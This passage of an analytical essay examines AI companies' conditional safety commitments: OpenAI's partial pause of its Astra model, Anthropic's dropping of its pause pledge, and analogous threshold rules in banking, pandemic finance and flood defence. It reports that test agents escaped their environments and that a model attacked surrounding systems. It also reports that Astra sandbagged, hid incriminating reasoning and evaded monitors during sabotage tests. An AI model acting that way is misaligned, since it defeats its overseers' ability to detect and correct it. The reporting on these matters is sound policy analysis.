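OpenAI has since adopted a more demanding rule for its monitoring. Staff on call are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. This resembles a rule-out standard for behaviour, because work stops unless someone can show that it is safe. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. The company still has to decide what the monitors should look for, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and the monitors can't detect harms that develop outside the company.

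Research Categories are a less demanding way to prepare for uncertain threats. OpenAI's 2025 list included long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, which both mattered in the break-in a year later. But OpenAI promised mainly to study these abilities, and said it would decide how long-range autonomy should affect its safeguards as the category matured. If it had specified a test for long-range autonomy at the start, it could have settled more clearly whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra protection.

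## What companies did when triggers fired or came close

A company usually makes an if-then commitment when a pause is still hypothetical. If the trigger fires, the company has to delay a model it has spent heavily to train while its competitors carry on. In February 2026, before its models had reached the thresholds that might have required a long pause, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. In August, OpenAI paused part of its work after finding that it might have built a model at its Critical level.

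### Why a company may break a sincere promise

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce today but won't be the best one to follow when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Patents are one of their examples. A government promises patents so that companies will pay for research. Once a company has invented a medicine, patients would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let anyone make it. But companies that expected this wouldn't have done the research.

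Similarly, many of the benefits of a commitment to pause come early, since it can attract staff who care about safety, encourage competitors to adopt similar policies and reassure regulators. Most of the burden comes later, and only if the trigger fires.

Suppose a company values the early benefits of promising to pause at 10. It sees a 20 percent chance that it will have to pause for two years, at a cost of 2 per month. The expected cost is 0.2 × 48 = 9.6, so the promise is just worth making. If the trigger fires, the company already has the benefits and faces the full cost of 48. If it broke the promise, it would lose 15 in trust and bear 5 of the harm that an unprotected model might cause, for a total of 20. It would rather break the promise, but would have kept it if the pause had been shorter than ten months.

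A company that sincerely signs such a promise is forecasting its own conduct. Others who rely on the promise have to make the same forecast with less information. If staff and competitors had foreseen that the company in the example would not keep the promise, they would have given it little credit for signing.

Companies also abandon rules because they learn something. If a company discovers that pausing wouldn't reduce the risk, dropping the rule could be right. Outsiders will struggle to distinguish this from time inconsistency, because a company that wants to escape a burdensome rule has good reason to say it has learned that the rule was a mistake.

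### OpenAI's Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early test results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. OpenAI was applying a rule-out standard, since it acted before confirming the capability.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
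| 7 August | Announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

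Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down, so the episode doesn't show what the commitment would have done on its own. The rule in OpenAI's framework applied to Astra because of its capabilities. The two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model and had shown that OpenAI's research systems were insecure. OpenAI cited both when it explained the slowdown, but it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reports. Nobody outside the company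 can tell how much it would have paused if Astra had reached the threshold without a public incident a few weeks earlier.

It's also debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. The 2025 framework didn't specify safeguards for the Critical level and required a halt until the company had worked them out. OpenAI therefore had to write much of the "then" response after the "if" condition might already have been met.

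OpenAI continued Astra training and tests that met the new requirements, and staff moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. OpenAI could argue that this was consistent with the framework, because it didn't rate Astra Critical until 1 September, when it already considered the safeguards sufficient. But OpenAI decided both when Astra met the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

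### What the Astra safeguards cost

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without authorisation. The second danger could arise inside the company during training. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, so that a model that broke into one would have to defeat another barrier to reach the internet from there. It removed shared services that agents might exploit and encrypted saved copies of the model. It monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

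To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time on a set of jailbreaks that sought prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters checked requests that got past the model. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

Another test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

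OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, while one of its main methods for catching misbehaviour, monitoring, was getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

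OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini reports that experts consulted by Fortune thought the computing for investigating the break-in alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also extended its costly monitoring to customers who use Astra with tools.

The safeguards could also interrupt customers' harmless tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that the limits would stop some businesses and public agencies from using the model to find and fix their own security weaknesses.

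However, OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first announcement. At forecaster C's growth rate, a competitor that continued at full speed could have increased its models' time horizons by about 19 percent in that time. OpenAI lost less than that, because much of its research continued and the large run it had put on hold was for later versions of Astra.

### How critics read the Astra pause

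Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. She thought the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a delay of fixed length. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes both, also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and that neither had stopped development.

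Freedman's point implies that if researchers will resign over a broken commitment, a company has more to lose by breaking it and will accept a longer pause before giving way. Its conduct therefore depends partly on how easily its staff can find work elsewhere and how much they care about the rule when it applies. Freedman expected the length and strength of efforts to keep a commitment to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

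Others asked whether OpenAI had acted too late. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Both views can be right, since OpenAI acted early on the evidence about Astra but late on the evidence that its research systems were insecure.

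OpenAI had also dissolved its preparedness team in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In August it began to rewrite the framework as a model approached the highest threshold. The changes it announced that month were stricter than its earlier practice, with more monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment during training, whereas time inconsistency would lead one to expect a company to rewrite its rules at such a moment and loosen them. The changes don't settle what OpenAI will promise about future pauses, because a rule can require better monitoring and still make it easier to avoid pausing.

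### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic revised its policy before its models had reached the higher thresholds, so it never had to choose between a long pause and openly breaking the old rule. Its main argument in the new policy was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

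Anthropic also cited its ambiguous test results and the difficulty of building the higher-level safeguards on its own. It could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The company also admitted that it had misjudged politics. In 2023 it recognised that it might not be able to meet the higher requirements alone. It hoped that by the time models were capable enough to trigger them, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help. Instead, governments moved slowly, and US policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

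The original policy therefore depended on a forecast about governments, even though it contained no timeline for AI. If governments had been ready to impose the same safeguards on everyone, Anthropic would have given up much less by keeping its promise. Someone who accepted the policy in 2023 with no view on AI timelines still had to judge whether political support would arrive before the capabilities.

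Anthropic kept its existing protections and divided the rest of the policy into commitments it would meet alone and recommendations for the whole industry. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report if Anthropic decides to continue partly because its models add little to the risk competitors create. Williams and Freund welcome the duty to match competitors, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

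### Pressure to find that a capability is absent

Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason for it. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He thought this could greatly damage the company and do little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he feared that the pressure would grow.

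His account shows that a very strict "then" part gives staff a reason to lower their risk estimates. Suppose the evidence suggests a 12 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the rule requires a pause at 10 percent. Staff could avoid a pause of several years by lowering their estimate three points, and an outsider would have no way to tell. They would have much less reason to do this if the rule required only a new filter. A report that no trigger has fired is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the trigger would require a drastic response.

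Karnofsky argues that a company can describe its risks more honestly if the description doesn't automatically force it to stop. But an honest report may then have no effect. Williams and Freund think that a company would cause less alarm by publicly reporting unacceptable risk and releasing the model anyway than by pausing. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

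One remedy would be to let an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The evaluator wouldn't lose revenue from a pause, although it might still feel pressure if it depended on the company for work or access. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of risk reports only when a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic says it is already running trials of wider review.

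### Whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone

Many people who followed Anthropic thought it had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking the rule later. He agrees that the company should not pause merely because it once said it would, but thinks it must still accept the consequences of breaking its word.

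Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a similar view. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it, so he supports its removal but wants the company held to account. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

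The wording of the first policy supports Habryka's interpretation. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once quoted this passage in reply to a critic who said the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger now says he was explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

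Karnofsky denies that the policy was ever meant to bind Anthropic regardless of what others did. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that he and METR had recommended exceptions for reckless competitors since 2023. He hoped that companies' policies would speed up their work on safeguards and prepare the way for regulation. A substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a stronger commitment.

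Williams and Freund agree that the old commitments were conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct the belief that they were binding. The change worried them less than it worried others because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They first reacted negatively, but came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. They would have liked more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work. They think a company that blames competition for its decision should push harder for regulation.

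Some of the disagreement arose because the policy's exceptions had changed. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition wouldn't have qualified, so readers had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors didn't. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception that made the promise conditional on competitors' conduct, but many people still understood the promise as it had been in 2023.

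Insiders also knew more than outsiders about how long the commitment to pause was likely to last. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, as saying that many staff could follow discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and kept the commitment in its published policy until February 2026. Outsiders who relied on it in the meantime were forecasting that it would last, without knowing about the internal discussions.

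After Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause, Habryka created a prediction market on the question. By 1 April 2026, the market's probability was about zero.

### Escape clauses and forecasts about competitors

An escape clause is meant to stop a careful developer from falling behind a careless one. Without one, a commitment could leave the most dangerous models with the companies that worry least about them. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company could use the clause only after exhausting other options, such as lobbying intensively for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe.

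The table shows how Anthropic's approach to competitors changed.

| Version | Starting point | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | The same | Could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Keep ASL-3 protections | Will adopt stronger safeguards if competitors do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

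To use the 2024 clause, Anthropic would have had to predict whether a competitor was about to cross a threshold and judge whether the competitor's safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. Both are difficult because companies keep their most advanced models secret. Karnofsky says even a competitor's capabilities can be hard to know, particularly when it uses a model only internally or is still training it.

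People who rely on a commitment with an escape clause also have to forecast how often the clause will apply. Suppose a company has five serious competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of adopting equivalent safeguards. All five would do so only 33 percent of the time, so the company could use the clause about two-thirds of the time. Even with a 90 percent chance for each competitor, it could use the clause 41 percent of the time. The clause is also most likely to apply when the race is close, because several companies may then reach the same threshold within months.

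Under the 2024 wording, a company could act on a prediction about a competitor before the competitor had done anything. If two companies each expect the other to cross a threshold without safeguards, both may lower their own safeguards, which would make both predictions true.

The clause also assumed that Anthropic would add little to a risk that someone else had already created. Suppose the first unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and each further one adds two percentage points. Every company after the first can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. But if four more companies follow, together they add eight points, nearly as much as the first company did, and bring the total risk to 18 percent.

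Williams and Freund think that keeping the old rule and then using the clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its contribution was small even when it wasn't. Karnofsky doubted that using the clause would alarm the public, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. He thought other companies might then conclude they could discard their own commitments whenever these became inconvenient.

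Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer has to wait for a competitor to cross a threshold first, as the old clause required. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could now be the first to cross one, and that its contribution to the risk might then be large. He expects companies to use competitors' behaviour as an excuse to proceed with almost anything if they would lose a lot by stopping.

Karnofsky replies that a pause by one company would not make the others pause. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see it as a chance to catch up. This is also a forecast about competitors, and much of the disagreement over the new policy is about whether that forecast is right. Anthropic could consistently reject pausing alone and still support a pause that applies to everyone. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development.

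### Retroactive commitments

Anthropic's change of policy supports the view that commitments weaken as the danger approaches. In response, some critics propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would act now as though they had signed what a careful person would have written several years ago.

In 2020, someone might have called for a pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Critics argue that models have since done this, or something close to it, along with other things that person might have listed as reasons to pause. Developers largely carried on. The critics want companies to stop until safety researchers have agreed on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They also think companies should act when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

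Recent events give the argument some support. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to attack the systems around its test would probably have alarmed many people in 2020. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2026 that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Someone writing a rule in 2020 also had no finished model to sell, so they would not have felt the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

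But no company signed these commitments, so passing the imagined thresholds doesn't show that anyone broke a promise. The critics also know which thresholds models have passed, and can choose their list accordingly. People in 2020 might have included abilities that turned out to be fairly harmless at the levels they had in mind. Anthropic later judged that it had made this sort of mistake in its first policy, which treated an early ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. A pause that lasts until researchers agree could also go on forever.

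The argument is more useful as a warning about how people react when a model crosses a threshold. A capability that sounds alarming years in advance may arrive gradually, in a model that millions of people already use for ordinary work. A company may have written its rule expecting the crossing to settle the debate about danger, as Anthropic did in 2023. Judging whether companies will comply requires predicting how dangerous the capability will seem once people are used to models that nearly have it.

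### Short pauses and long ones

OpenAI and Anthropic faced very different burdens. A third case, Anthropic's earlier experience with ASL-3, shows that the company kept one commitment and dropped another.

| Commitment | Time needed for the safeguards | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, 2025 | 20 months, mostly before the trigger fired | Activated the safeguards without a pause |
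| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, 2026 | Weeks, building on earlier safeguards | Paused part of its work, then released the model |
| Anthropic's higher levels, 2026 | Years, probably with government help | Dropped the commitment to pause before the trigger fired |

This pattern fits the example of a company that keeps its promise only if the pause is shorter than ten months. OpenAI could extend safeguards it had been improving since its first High-rated cyber model in February. Anthropic's models might need protection against weight theft by states within two years, and the company saw no way to provide that protection in time.

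Three cases are too few to prove that the difference comes from what each company stood to lose. OpenAI's trigger had fired, or was about to, while Anthropic was still deciding what it would do in the future. OpenAI also faced a serious public incident and the possible loss of more researchers, which gave it unusually strong reasons not to carry on as before. Anthropic faced no comparable incident in February. In August, a few days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios.

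When he defended the new policy in February, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would pause or slow its development significantly because of this kind of commitment. OpenAI's action is some evidence against this, since its framework led it to hold back work on a valuable model. But the pause was short and partial, and the break-in may have caused much of it. It's good evidence that a company will accept a delay of a few weeks, but little evidence about whether it would accept a year's delay.

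To predict whether a company will comply, outsiders therefore need to estimate how long it would have to pause. That depends on how much longer the safeguards take to build than the warning period lasts, so the estimate requires the same forecasts of lead time and growth used to set the trigger. It can be rough, because it mainly has to distinguish weeks from years. If the pause would last years, people who rely on the rule also have to predict what competitors and governments will do.

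The next burdensome trigger may concern alignment, and nobody knows how far ahead companies would need to start preparing for it. On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to turn voluntary commitments into mandatory standards. Mink notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki gave no numerical trigger for a pause and did not say how long one should last.

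## How threshold rules have fared outside AI

If-then commitments for AI are only a few years old, but central banks, regulators and governments have used similar rules for decades. Most of these rules name a condition instead of a date, but the people who wrote them still had to forecast something. Some of the forecasts were badly wrong but did little damage, while some rules failed even though their conditions were clear.

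### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

In August 2013, the Bank of England's main interest rate had been at 0.5 percent for more than four years. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, wanted to assure households and businesses that it wouldn't raise the rate at the first sign of recovery, so it announced that it didn't intend to raise it at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. The committee had considered promising low rates for a fixed period, but the Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) argues that a condition would tell people more about how the committee would respond to events.

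The threshold included a warning margin. Unemployment was 7.8 percent, and the Bank's staff estimated that the rate consistent with stable inflation in the medium term was about 6.5 percent. The committee expected to begin withdrawing its support before unemployment fell that far, so it set the threshold between the two, at 7 percent. Reaching the threshold would lead to a review but would not automatically raise interest rates.

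The rule also had three escape clauses, called "knockouts". One relied on a forecast. The promise would lapse if the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher in 18 to 24 months.

Nobody knew how much productivity would recover, and the committee chose an unemployment threshold partly so that it could set policy without an explicit judgement about this. If each worker produces more, companies can meet rising demand without hiring many people, and unemployment falls slowly.

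The Bank of England still published a forecast of when unemployment would reach 7 percent. Its *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave even odds that this would happen before the forecast period ended in the third quarter of 2016. The table compares that estimate with later ones from City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*; the OBR, the UK's fiscal watchdog, in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013); a Reuters survey cited in the Bank's *Minutes January 2014* (2014); and the Bank's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014).

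| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When unemployment would reach 7% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Bank of England | Even odds by the third quarter of 2016 |
| November 2013 | Bank of England | Two in five chance by the fourth quarter of 2014 |
| December 2013 | OBR | Second quarter of 2015 |
| January 2014 | Outside forecasters surveyed by Reuters | February 2015 |
| February 2014 | Bank of England | By spring 2014 |

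Unemployment averaged 6.9 percent in the three months to February 2014. The Bank had expected unemployment to take about three years to fall to the threshold, but it took about six months. By the February report, almost half a million more people had found work, while productivity had barely improved. How long the rule lasted depended largely on productivity, which the committee had kept out of it.

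A promise to hold rates until 2016 would have tied the Bank to this mistaken forecast. Its promise depended on a condition instead, so it could reassess the economy. This supports the main claim for if-then commitments, that a rule can still work when the predicted timeline is wrong.

But the threshold turned out to be a poor guide to policy. By February 2014, staff had lowered their estimate of the stable unemployment rate to between 6 and 6.5 percent. The committee thought the economy still had room to grow and replaced the rule with broader guidance about spare capacity. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) records that the interest rate stayed at 0.5 percent and that financial markets hardly reacted to the change. The Bank didn't raise the rate above 0.5 percent until August 2018.

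The US Federal Reserve had a similar experience. In December 2012, it replaced a promise to keep rates very low until at least mid-2015 with an unemployment threshold of 6.5 percent (*The MPC’s Forward Guidance*, 2013), which it said was consistent with that date. Unemployment again fell faster than expected. The Federal Reserve dropped the threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7 percent, and first raised rates in December 2015.

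Both central banks changed their rules as the condition approached, much as Anthropic did. They had a plausible reason, since unemployment had become a less reliable sign of spare capacity. They could also tolerate the forecasting error, because a central bank can change its interest rate within weeks, at its next meeting, and reverse a mistake later. A developer whose safeguard takes two years to build would have been in serious trouble if its trigger had fired more than two years earlier than expected.

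### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2014, donors were slow to raise money to fight Ebola in West Africa. The World Bank responded by launching the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which included a form of insurance for the world's poorest countries. In 2017, investors bought $320 million of bonds, and insurers took on another $105 million of risk. They earned regular payments, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of the money, which would go towards fighting it. Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time* reports the World Bank's estimate that such a facility could have released about $100 million for Ebola as early as July 2014.

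For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the main conditions were:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank support;
- at least two countries had each had 20 or more deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of cases;
- the number of cases in eligible countries was growing exponentially.

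The World Bank worked with the World Health Organization to choose the conditions, using historical data on each disease. The conditions therefore relied on a forecast that the next serious outbreak would spread and show up in official statistics much as earlier ones had.

The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By July 2019 it had killed about 1,700 people, nearly seven times the 250 deaths required for a payout, as Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) recount in *The devil's in the detail*. But the rules also required 20 deaths in a second country, and neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few. A separate cash fund, run by a committee that could use its judgement, paid out $61.4 million for this outbreak and one the year before.

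The COVID-19 outbreak met the conditions late. China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019. The 12-week wait and two more weeks of data made 9 April the earliest possible date for a payout. On that day, the independent firm that checked the conditions decided that cases in eligible countries weren't growing fast enough. Deaths worldwide had passed 100,000 by the time Gulf Times reported the decision. A week later, with newer data, the firm found that the outbreak did qualify.

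On 27 April, the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The total was the most it could pay for a coronavirus, because its terms released all of one $150 million class of insurance but only a sixth of the other $275 million class. The recipients had all the money by the end of September.

The delay mattered because the cost of responding to an outbreak can rise quickly. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the estimated monthly cost of an effective response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak rose from $5 million to $490 million in four months. At that pace, the cost would rise about 40-fold during the minimum wait of 14 weeks. Slow test results similarly reduce an AI trigger's warning margin.

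Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, attributes much of the delay to the growth condition. Case numbers are erratic early in an outbreak, so measuring growth over a longer period is more reliable but delays the result. He adds that if reported cases had followed a slightly different path, the bonds might not have paid at all. All seven conditions had to hold at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being met in time, the chance of meeting all seven would be only 48 percent.

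The bonds did solve the compliance problem. Investors had handed over their money in advance and the firm's decision was binding, so nobody had to choose to pay when the conditions were met. But investors who accept such terms want conditions that cannot be disputed, and officials can usually confirm those only after an outbreak is well under way. The cash fund was faster because its committee could act on weaker evidence.

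The bonds were not a complete failure, because the payout was almost twice the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. The World Bank nevertheless let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

### Capital thresholds for US banks

A rule in US banking law is closer to a frontier safety framework, because it sets a series of thresholds with a required response at each. A bank's capital is, roughly, the value of its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1991, Congress required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital fell, after they had been slow to deal with hundreds of failing lenders. The table gives one of the measures for each level.

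| Level | Capital | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | None |
| Undercapitalised | Less than 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 6% | Regulators must take stricter measures |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

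The aim was to fix or close a bank while it still had enough capital to cover its losses, so that the government's deposit insurance fund wouldn't have to. This assumed that capital would fall slowly enough for regulators to act before it ran out.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the banks that fell below the 8 percent level or its equivalents between 2006 and the third quarter of 2010.

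| Outcome by September 2010 | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open, and neither undercapitalised nor on the problem list | 30 |
| Total | 569 |

Another 25 banks failed without ever crossing a threshold that required action. Nearly half of the 270 failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at banks that hadn't gone through it. All four regulators told GAO that the rule wasn't designed for such a rapid decline.

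The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that regulators had generally applied the rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited its effect. Capital is a late signal because a bank's balance sheet often shows a loss only after the loans have gone bad. Problems with management, earnings or loan quality usually appear earlier.

Regulators often saw these early signs. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. But the law set a strict rule only for the late signal and let regulators decide how to respond to the early ones. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before a bank failed or became undercapitalised.

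The figures may make the rule look worse than it was. They leave out banks that raised more capital to stay clear of the thresholds, an effect that regulators described as one of the rule's benefits. They also come from an exceptionally severe crisis, in which many banks would have failed under any rule.

But a similar problem returned in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures the year before, as GAO points out, but their rapid growth was a warning sign. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021 and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with 33 percent at a typical similar bank. Supervisors had identified concerns as early as 2018 but didn't escalate them in time, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

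In 1991, before the law existed, GAO's *Bank Supervision* recommended a remedy, a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. GAO repeated the idea of triggers other than capital in 2011 and 2024, but Congress had not adopted it by February 2026. One obstacle is that experts agree less about early signs of trouble. Fast growth, for example, may mean that a bank is reckless or just successful.

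An AI trigger that required proof of a dangerous ability would take effect late, which is also the weakness of a capital threshold. The rule-out standard is meant to avoid that delay.

### The Thames Estuary plan

Flood defence offers the best case for planning by conditions. The Thames Barrier, which began operating in 1982, protects London from North Sea surges. As the sea rises, London will eventually need to improve or replace it. When the Environment Agency prepared its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012), it expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by the end of the century, but it also considered an extreme rise of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme rise straight away could waste billions of pounds, but building for the expected one could leave the city exposed.

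The planners instead set out several possible sequences of works. For each major step, they estimated the sea level at which the existing defences would no longer be adequate. They then worked back from that level, allowing for the time needed to plan and build the next defences, to find the point at which a decision would be needed. The Agency monitors sea level and other conditions and reviews the plan regularly. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decisions come earlier.

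Suppose a city's barrier is adequate until the sea has risen another 60 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea could rise by up to 1 centimetre a year, the city must decide on a replacement by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres. If the fastest plausible rate is half a centimetre a year, the city can wait until the rise reaches 50 centimetres.

Someone who expects the sea to reach the 60-centimetre limit in 2090 and someone who expects this in 2150 can both accept the 40-centimetre rule. The more optimistic person loses little, because the two decision points are only 10 centimetres apart. By contrast, Forecasters C and D, with a lead time of 24 months, wanted triggers that differed by a factor of 14.

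The plan has already adapted to new evidence. After a review of the plan's first ten years, the Agency said in 2023 that defences upstream of the barrier would have to be raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than it had planned. It could change that deadline without redoing the whole plan. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Netherlands also plans flood defences by monitoring and adapting, and that US defence planners and financial supervisors use the same approach in their own fields.

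The plan still needs a forecast of how fast the sea could rise during construction. In the example, if the rate doubled to 2 centimetres a year just after the city decided, the sea would reach the limit in ten years, a decade before the new barrier was ready. Planners take this possibility seriously because large ice sheets might melt faster than expected. They also have to estimate how long construction will take, and they rely on future governments to pay for it. The largest decision, whether to build the barrier, is more than a decade away, so the hardest test of compliance is still to come.

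A plan for sea-level rise has a great advantage over any plan for AI because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges measure it directly. It has risen by only a few millimetres a year in recent decades. At that rate, it would rise little during a 20-year project.

### The European Union's deficit limit

The European Union's budget rule failed for a different reason. The 1992 Maastricht Treaty capped annual government deficits at 3 percent of GDP, and a later pact set out a procedure that could end in fines for euro countries.

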